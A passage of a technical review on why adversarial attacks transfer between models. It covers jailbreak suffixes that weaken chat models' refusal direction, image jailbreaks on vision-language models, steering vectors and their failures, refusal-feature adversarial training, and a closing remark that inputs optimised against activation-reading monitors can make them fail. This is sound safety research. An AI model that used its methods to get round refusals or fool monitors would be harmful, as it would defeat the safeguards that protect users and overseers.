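A correlation among existing models doesn't establish cause, so Angell and colleagues also changed the similarity. They trained a student model on a teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and added 5,120 of the student's own refusals to keep its safety training intact. The student never saw the teacher's answers to harmful requests. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.14 in three pairs of models from different families. With Gemma 2 27B as teacher and Qwen 2.5 14B as student, it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from 44 shared neighbours to 59.

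Transfer from student to teacher rose in all three pairs, but the first version of this test is less informative than it appears because it used the fixed set of 10,329 prompts. The score averages the teacher's results over the prompts that work well on the student. The teacher did not change during the experiment, so the score could change only when the selection of prompts did. In an example from Angell's talk, a well-known role-play prompt worked on Qwen 2.5 7B but rarely on Llama 3.1 8B. After learning from Llama's harmless answers, Qwen mostly refused it too. Such a prompt drops out of the selection, which raises the transfer score. On the fixed prompts, the student therefore became a better predictor of its teacher's weaknesses, which is still a notable result for training on harmless answers alone.

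In the second version, the researchers made new suffixes on each student before and after training. The suffixes made after training transferred better in every comparison, and the gain was larger for the larger models. This is evidence that resemblance increases transfer.

Training made both the student's activations and its answers more like the teacher's, so the result doesn't show which similarity matters for transfer. The researchers also aimed each suffix at a harmful answer the student had written, and a trained student writes more like its teacher. An experiment that changed the activations while keeping the outputs fixed, or the reverse, could separate the two effects. Until then, the simpler explanation is that the two models came to compute more similar functions.

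### What a suffix has to do on the second model

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026) studied individual suffixes in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four models and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. They checked which properties of a request and a suffix were associated with success.

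How similar a new request's subject was to that of the request used to make the suffix explained at most 5 percent of the variation in success. Three measurements of the activation at the end of the prompt explained much more: how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction, how far the suffix moves the activation back along that direction (the push), and how far the suffix shifts it perpendicular to that direction.

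The table gives the effect of each measurement in a statistical model that includes all three. Raising a measurement by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by 2.7 if its effect is 1, and by 20 if its effect is 3.

| Suffix made on | Tested on | Refusal signal of the request | Push | Perpendicular shift | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | same model | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 | 69% |
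| Vicuna 13B | same model | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B | same model | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | same model | −0.18 | 1.06 | 0.53 | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 3B | −1.26 | 1.34 | 0.53 | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | −1.64 | −0.99 | 1.59 | 4% |

Within a model, the push away from refusal is the most consistent predictor. The perpendicular shift has a smaller effect, and its sign varies between models. Suffixes transferred from Llama to Qwen follow much the same pattern as Qwen's own. So few suffixes transferred from Qwen to Llama that none of the effects in the last row is distinguishable from zero. Ball and colleagues describe Llama 3.2 as the more strongly aligned of the two, so a suffix that works on it may be more than strong enough to work on Qwen.

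These numbers are more useful for describing success than for predicting it. The push depends on the request and the suffix, so a researcher has to run both through a model to measure it, and by then could just read the answer. The researchers got some causal evidence by changing the suffix search on Llama 3.2 to favour a larger push. The success rate rose from 1.4 to 2.1 percent at the best setting, but fell below 1 percent when they weighted the push too heavily. A larger push therefore helps a little, though the experiment involved only one model.

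The results suggest why a suffix can transfer between models whose refusal directions don't match. The suffix is text, which each model converts into its own activations, so it can weaken refusal in both models even if they use different directions for it. Most suffixes fail to do this. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin et al., 2025) attributes the failures to overfitting, since the search can exploit details of the source model that no other model has.

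### Why image jailbreaks rarely transfer

Some text jailbreaks transfer between chat models, and many image perturbations transfer between classifiers. So it was a surprise when *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) and work by Rando and colleagues (2024) reported that image jailbreaks seemed not to transfer between models that take both images and text as input. Gupta and colleagues proposed their distinction between attacks on inputs and attacks on activations to explain this.

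Many of these models have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small network called a projector converts those into vectors of the size the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them along with the text. Developers train the projector separately for each model. According to Gupta and colleagues, an image therefore acts on the language model like a perturbation added to its activations, and such a perturbation works only on a model with matching directions.

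They first tested the distinction on simpler systems, ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. They made universal perturbations that pushed images of one class into another. Perturbations of the input worked about as well on new networks as on the original ones, or slightly less well. Perturbations of a hidden layer worked on the original networks but rarely on new ones, with occasional exceptions in the first layer.

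The ten networks could have detected the same features despite the result for hidden layers. The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, so two networks with identical features in a different order would also fail this test. The input perturbations were also unusually strong. Even the smallest L∞ limit was 0.25, which is about 64 on the 0 to 255 scale if the colour values run from 0 to 1. A pattern that strong could contain plain visual evidence for the new class.

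The language-model version of the experiment used 80 freely adjustable vectors, placed in front of a request as though they were words. These made the original model produce harmful answers, but usually didn't work on other models with vectors of the same size. They did transfer between models whose representations were closely aligned.

Gupta and colleagues then returned to models that read pictures, making text suffixes on two models at a time and testing them on 14 others. The same suffix could work on every request for one model and on none for another, and transfer seemed strongest between models built on the same language model. Sharing an image encoder made little or no difference, which is unsurprising because the test used no pictures. The test shows that text jailbreaks transfer between the language models inside these systems.

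*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, the 2026 version of the work, provides better evidence by changing the alignment. It reports that aligning the models' representations is enough to restore transfer, both for image jailbreaks and for attacks on language models' activations.

The explanation for why text differs from images is less convincing. Text also passes through a model-specific part, the table that assigns a vector to each token, and model families often split text into tokens differently. A more important difference may be that a text attack can only use tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which the model has seen in training. An image attack can vary the pixels almost continuously until the projector produces vectors that no word or ordinary photograph would. A language model's reaction to such vectors is probably an accident of its training, so there is little reason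 for a second model to react the same way.

### Why image patterns transfer between CLIP encoders

In 2025, Huang and colleagues made universal patterns that worked on unseen CLIP encoders and on the captioning system BLIP2. If every image attack behaved like a perturbation of activations, these patterns should have failed on both.

The two kinds of attack depend on different properties of the second model. CLIP encoders all learn to match pictures with captions, so they have to respond alike to anything that affects which caption fits. A pattern that resembles a book cover, or that matches a phrase chosen by the attacker, uses a distinction that every encoder has learned. Once the encoder misreads the image, the rest of the system passes on the error as it would a correct reading. An image jailbreak has to stop the language model from refusing, which pictures don't normally do. Training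 on captions and photographs doesn't give different models a shared way for images to have this effect.

On this account, an image jailbreak should transfer better if it works through what the picture depicts, such as readable text, than if it works through vectors peculiar to one projector. It also fits the earlier "sea lion" experiments, where patterns made on one ImageNet classifier disturbed others but rarely made them predict the intended label. Huang and colleagues made their patterns on many encoders at once, which favours distinctions that all the encoders share. Gupta and colleagues made perturbations on up to seven networks together, but using more networks did not improve transfer. Their networks differed only in random seed, so one of them may already have had most of the features the others shared.

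### What two models need to have in common

An input perturbation transfers if both models respond to it in the same way. Shared data, a similar design or a common component can each lead to this, but none is necessary in every case. An activation perturbation transfers only if the second model also has a matching direction in the same coordinates.

What matters most for transfer can depend on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compares pairs of systems that detect faked pictures. Transfer depended more on a shared network design for one attack, and more on shared pretraining and training data for another. A review of image classifiers, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), also reports that one method for targeted attacks works better on models with designs similar to the source model's.

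The most direct link between two models is a shared component. Many chat models are fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. *One Leak Away* (2025) tested whether the original model's activations can be used to predict which jailbreaks will work on the fine-tuned versions. For versions of Llama 2 7B Chat, simple readouts from about the 15th layer onward predicted success on an unseen version with around 75 percent accuracy or more. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many of the jailbreaks succeeded. If three quarters failed, always predicting failure would be 75 percent accurate. Still, someone with access only to the public original can apparently learn something about the weaknesses of private models fine-tuned from it.

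Models can also become alike because their developers trained them for the same goal. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares the inputs to which different image classifiers are most sensitive. By this measure, ordinary classifiers had almost nothing in common with one another or with adversarially trained ones. Adversarially trained classifiers are harder to fool, but they resembled one another even when their designs differed, and attacks transferred better within this group. A simple attack transferred about as well within the group as a method designed for transfer. The robust networks are probably alike because adversarial training removes many of the features a network could otherwise use, which leaves them fewer ways to differ.

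If an attack made on one model fails on another, that is weak evidence that the second model is safe. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* points out that a low success rate may only mean that the attacker's model was a poor match for the target. On the altered digits, attacks did not transfer between the linear and quadratic classifiers of 2017, but direct attacks worked on both.

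## Using shared directions to steer, defend and inspect models

A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It is a universal perturbation of a hidden layer instead of the input, and the person applying it is usually a researcher or developer who wants the change. The vector that made thirteen chat models refuse harmless requests is one example. Researchers have since made steering vectors for hundreds of other concepts, and their results show how useful shared directions are in practice.

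### One vector for every prompt

The usual recipe, contrastive activation addition, starts with questions $x_i$ that each have an answer $y_i^+$ showing the behaviour and an answer $y_i^-$ that doesn't. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations for the two answers, and steering adds a multiple of it to the activation $a$:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[a(x_i,y_i^+) - a(x_i,y_i^-)\big], \qquad a' = a + \lambda v .$$

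The number $\lambda$ sets the steering strength, and a negative $\lambda$ suppresses the behaviour. The change doesn't have to be imperceptible, so the practical limit on $\lambda$ is the damage it does to the rest of the model's output.

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, found their vectors differently. At each layer, they trained a non-linear predictor $f$ to tell from the activation $a_i$ of prompt $i$ whether the prompt involved a given concept. They then computed

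$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(a_i)\,\nabla f(a_i)^\top$$

and took its top eigenvector, which is the direction along which the predictor's output changes most, on average over the prompts. This is much the same calculation as finding the first singular direction of CaffeNet's normals, and it has the same blind spot. Reversing a gradient leaves $M$ unchanged, so different prompts may need pushes of opposite sign, while steering uses one sign for all of them.

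The researchers added the vectors at every layer and every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, this produced Shakespearean English or dishonest answers, and adding two vectors together produced both at once. The final version appeared in *Science* in February 2026 as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, the study covers 512 concepts, and finding and applying a vector took under a minute on one graphics processor with fewer than 500 training examples. Newer and larger models were easier to steer. The researchers could not test closed models such as Claude.

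### The token that supplies the vector

How many concepts researchers can steer with vectors depends heavily on how they extract the vectors. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tested the same 512 concepts on Llama 3.1 8B with the same kind of predictor, and varied only which token's activations they used. The four candidate tokens come at the end of every prompt, where the chat template marks the start of the model's turn. The table gives the percentage of concepts they could steer.

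| Token used | Fears | Love of a place | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the header | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
| The word "assistant" | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 78.8 | 26.6 |
| Marker that closes the header | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 99.0 | 49.3 |
| Line break | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
| Token chosen by attention | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 99.0 | 78.2 |

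Beaglehole and colleagues used the marker that closes the header, which works for nearly all moods but only about one in ten fears. The method in the last row instead chooses a token for each layer. Half the training prompts begin with an instruction to adopt the concept, such as a fear of marriage, and the method picks the token that attends most strongly to that instruction. Also changing the training labels and the choice of layers raised the success rate to about 95 percent.

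Failing to steer a model is therefore weak evidence that it has no direction for a concept, and succeeding doesn't show that the direction used is the only one. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, extracted vectors for the same behaviours using seven styles of prompt. The vectors worked about equally well, yet their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Some pairs were nearly perpendicular, like the refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found.

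### Inputs that move the wrong way

The success rates above count concepts, but a vector that works on average for a concept can still fail on many inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's opinions and behaviour. For each question, they recorded how the gap between the two answers' scores changed with $\lambda$. If the vector works, the gap should move toward the answer that shows the behaviour. In several sets, it moved the other way for almost half the questions.

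Braun and colleagues found the same on 36 sets with Llama 2 7B. For about a third of questions, the desired answer became less likely, which does not always change the model's choice. The share ranged from 3 to 50 percent depending on the behaviour. If the effects on individual questions follow a bell curve, a share of one third means the average effect is only 0.43 times the standard deviation. The average is about 1.9 times the standard deviation when the share is 3 percent, and zero when it is 50 percent.

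These figures would be respectable for an attack, since a pattern that fools a classifier on two thirds of photographs is a serious weakness. But a safety measure is not much use if it backfires on one third of requests.

Part of the problem is that the vectors capture things other than the behaviour. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, so the training data favoured neither letter. Even so, the vectors often worked much better with one letter than the other, and the better letter depended on the behaviour. The same happened with "Yes" and "No". For some behaviours, these biases explained a large part of the variation in the vectors' effect between questions, though much of it remained unexplained.

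The rest may come from behaviours that don't correspond to one direction. Braun and colleagues compared the activation difference for each training question with the average difference. Steering had larger effects and backfired less often when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. Braun's later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), concludes that vectors are unreliable when a single linear direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. The results of Davarmanesh and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the direction exists but the method for extracting it misses it. But none of the seven prompt styles did clearly better than the others on these multiple-choice behaviours, which favours Braun's explanation.

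*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts steering failures by the geometry of the activations. Depending on the family of concepts, 30 to 90 percent of failed prompts had activations that pointed against the steering direction. The researchers interpret this to mean that the model does not encode the concept for those prompts. Some of these prompts may instead start further from the boundary and need stronger steering. Another 10 to 35 percent of failures were indistinguishable from successes on every property the researchers measured.

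Larger models can also undo steering partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and Servaes (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B toward the topic of body positions while it answered a math question. They describe cases in which the model corrected itself and went back to the question. They tested only harmless distractions, so it is unknown whether the same process resists steering toward harmful content.

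### Side effects

A vector that changes the intended behaviour may also change others. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured this trade-off in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj steered each model up and down on seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal and hallucination, for a total of 56 settings. For each setting, Raj picked the strength with the largest effect among those that kept the loss of accuracy on three general tests within a fixed limit, allowing for sampling error, and then checked the choice on new questions.

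| Permitted loss of accuracy | Settings with a usable strength | Settings that also passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

Steering had nearly the same effect on new questions as on those used for selection. Across all the selected strengths, it shifted the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on new questions and 12.5 points on the selection questions. Most failures occurred because accuracy fell too far. With the loss limited to 1 point, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the limit. Raj notes that some of these failures may reflect sampling error, since a loss of 1 point is hard to rule out with about 1,500 questions per test.

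The budget limits losses only in the abilities it measures. With the strengths chosen for a 3-point budget, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by an average of 10.2 points. The drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 settings, because Raj used just 64 problems, but the average drop is large enough to take seriously.

Multiple-choice results also poorly predicted the models' free-form answers. Raj had another model rate those answers from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed each behaviour.

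| Behaviour | Steered down | Not steered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy responded as intended in both directions. Steering toward refusal did not increase it, and steering in either direction slightly increased hallucination. Raj did not check the ratings against human judgement, and each behaviour had only 24 prompts, so the small differences may not mean much.

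Steering can have side effects on safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering made jailbreaks more successful. Scores on two tests of general knowledge typically changed by less than 5 points, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the problem.

### Training against a shared perturbation

Shared directions are also a natural target for defence. Ordinary adversarial training looks for the worst perturbation of each image separately. In 2018, Shafahi and colleagues proposed universal adversarial training, which looks for one perturbation $\delta$ that is worst for the whole training set and adjusts the network's weights $w$ to withstand it:

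$$\min_w \; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(w;\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on an image $x_i$ with label $y_i$. Each training step changes the perturbation to raise the loss and the weights to lower it, so the method takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

A universal attacker is weaker than one who can tailor the perturbation to each image. Suppose there are two images and two possible perturbations. One perturbation raises the loss on the first image by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, and the other does the reverse. A tailored attack raises the average loss by 3, but using either perturbation on both images raises it by only 1.5. A network that withstands tailored attacks of a given size therefore also withstands universal attacks of that size, but one that withstands universal attacks may not withstand tailored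 ones.

This explains why defending against universal perturbations can reduce accuracy on clean images less than defending against tailored attacks. Training against tailored attacks lowered the clean accuracy of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks by 7 to 16 points. In 2019, Mummadi and colleagues introduced shared adversarial training, in which small groups of training images share a perturbation. The method is the same as ordinary adversarial training when each group has one image, and becomes the universal version when one group contains the whole dataset. They found that sharing improved the trade-off between accuracy and robustness to universal perturbations. The universal perturbations that still fooled the resulting networks were clearly visible and showed patterns of the target scene.

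Both methods keep updating the perturbation as the network changes, unlike the brief retraining in 2017, which used batches of ten fixed patterns and left the network vulnerable to new ones.

### Training a chat model to refuse without its refusal direction

In 2024, Yu and colleagues proposed a corresponding defence for chat models, called refusal feature adversarial training. It removes the refusal direction from the model's activations on harmful requests and trains the model to refuse anyway. Removing the direction simulates a jailbreak, because many jailbreaks weaken the same direction, and it avoids the slow search for an adversarial string at every training step. They reported that three chat models became more resistant to several kinds of attack.

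The model may learn to refuse along another direction that is just as easy to remove. The earlier two-coordinate model refuses when $x_1 + x_2$ is greater than 3, with harmful requests at (2, 2) and harmless ones at (1, 1). If it is trained to refuse harmful requests even when $x_1$ is removed, it could learn to refuse when $2x_2$ is greater than 3. Harmful requests would still score 4 and harmless ones 2, and removing $x_1$ would have no effect. But the model would answer every harmful request if $x_2$ were removed, a perturbation that wasn't used in training.

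A developer can reduce this risk by recomputing the direction as training proceeds, so that the perturbation keeps matching the refusal signal as it changes. This still covers only one direction at a time. Wollschläger and colleagues found several working directions in ordinary chat models, so an attacker who can edit activations would have others to try. Someone who can only write prompts has fewer options, because a prompt has to produce the change in activations through the model's own layers. A convincing evaluation of the defence would search the trained model for refusal directions from scratch.

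*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tests whether a single direction accounts for what a defence has taught a model. The researchers extracted a direction from the jailbreaks used in training. If it captures the defence, adding it to the undefended model should make that model refuse jailbreaks but have little effect on harmless requests, and subtracting it from the defended model should undo the protection. They first ran this experiment on one model, and the results replicated only partly on four others. The rate of mistaken refusals also varied between models. The researchers suggest that more tuning might produce better vectors, so the result doesn't rule out a single direction, but success on the first model was a poor basis for a general claim.

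### Predicting mistakes with universal patches

Universal perturbations can also help show what a model has learned. If a pattern makes a classifier label many different pictures as flies, it should contain something that the classifier associates with flies. Ordinary patterns are hard to interpret, so in 2022 Casper, Nadeau and colleagues used an image generator to make patches (*Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*). They adjusted the generator's internal activations instead of the pixels, which favours recognisable objects over static. Each patch covered one sixteenth of the picture and had to work on many pictures, in any position.

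The patches that made a ResNet-50 classify bees as flies contained coloured circles, which suggested that the network treats a bee with coloured balls nearby as a fly. To test this, the researchers pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network had labelled the original picture "bee" with 55 percent confidence and labelled the new one "fly" with 97 percent confidence.

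This is better evidence than how a pattern looks, because a patch might work through details that a person doesn't notice. The traffic light had the circles but none of the generator's other details. The prediction also concerned ordinary objects that nobody had optimised to fool the network.

The patches still worked when printed. Casper and colleagues made 100, printed the ten best, and photographed each beside nine household objects, such as a banana and a toaster. The network's average confidence in the target label was 31 percent. In a separate test on digital images, pasting in real photographs of the target gave an average confidence of only 0.2 percent.

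The evidence that the method works for inspecting networks is weaker. For most of the associations they demonstrate, the researchers tried up to ten natural objects, and they show the six pictures out of fifty in which the chosen object had the largest effect. They don't report how often a hypothesis was wrong, and they describe their evaluation as a proof of concept.

The associations also depended on what else was in the picture. Each patch was universal within one class of photographs, and patches that turned bees into flies looked different from patches that turned traffic lights into flies. This is hard to reconcile with a single "fly" direction that affects every picture in the same way, as in the nearly additive scores that Jetley and colleagues measured.

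### When changing a behaviour explains it

Casper and colleagues used their explanation to predict new mistakes. Most steering experiments run a weaker test, which is whether adding a vector is enough to change a behaviour. A vector can do that for reasons that have little to do with the concept it is named after, such as disrupting the model in general. The usual control, a random vector of the same length, is easy to outperform because in a space with thousands of dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to every direction of interest.

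In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) used a more demanding control. They took the activation differences $d_i$ that go into a steering vector, reversed the signs of a random subset, and averaged them all. The resulting vector comes from the same data and method but has no consistent meaning. They scaled all the vectors to have the same effect on unrelated text, and compared them with a vector that makes Qwen3 14B less sycophantic. None of 320 random vectors had a larger effect on sycophancy than the real one, but 4 of 320 sign-reversed vectors did. Because of those four, the real vector missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

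The four exceptions are less damaging than they seem, because the control is not independent of the vector it tests. If $u$ is the direction of the real vector, the cosine similarity between $u$ and a sign-reversed vector has a standard deviation of about

$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}_i(d_i\cdot u)}{\mathrm{rms}_i(\|d_i\|)},$$

where rms stands for the root mean square over the pairs. The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more data doesn't make the control more independent. In this case $A$ was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58, compared with 0.014 for random vectors. All four exceptions had cosine similarities above 0.80 with the real vector, so they were close to being copies of it.

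The effect grew steadily with similarity to the real vector. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a broad range of directions reduce sycophancy to some degree, but gives no reason to single out one of them as the model's own representation. The vector was also unreliable in the way Tan and colleagues described, since it shifted the model's answers the wrong way on at least 7 of the 128 test questions.

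Raj also used sign-reversed vectors and found that their average effect was close to zero. That average is uninformative by itself because a vector and its opposite are equally likely to come up, and their effects roughly cancel even if each is large.

Removing a direction tests whether the model needs it, but this test can also mislead. Suppose one part of a network adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so an experimenter who removes them together would conclude that neither matters, even though removing either one alone changes the score by 3. A claim that certain parts are irrelevant should therefore hold for every combination of removals, but there are far too many combinations to try.

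In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used an adversary to train and test an explanation of a small language model with 67 million parameters. They split the model's weight matrices into simple pieces, about 10,000 of which ended up in use, and trained a second network to predict which pieces matter at each token. On average, 205 pieces mattered. If the explanation is right, the rest can be switched off, fully or partly, in any combination, without changing the output. The adversary searches for the combination that changes the output most.

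This was roughly true for random combinations. The model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, the level the original model had reached after about 27 percent of its training. The researchers then let an adversary choose the combination. For each piece, it picked one setting and applied it across a batch of 128 texts, wherever that piece was unimportant according to the explanation. These settings together are a universal perturbation of the model's weights. The table shows how far the output moved from the original model's, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree.

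| Steps in the adversary's search | Divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

The explanation passes the test when the search is short but fails completely when it is long. It fails even though sharing the settings across texts makes the test easier to pass. An adversary that could choose new settings for every text would do at least as much damage, just as an attack tailored to one image is stronger than a universal one.

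Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, and interference suggests one reason why. At each token, the adversary controls almost 10,000 supposedly unimportant pieces. If each has a tiny leftover effect, the adversary can make these effects add up, just as an attacker can with a hundred small overlaps between features. Such a combination would never occur in normal use. But people who rely on an explanation for safety can't assume normal use, and inputs optimised against a monitor that reads activations can make it fail in a similar way.
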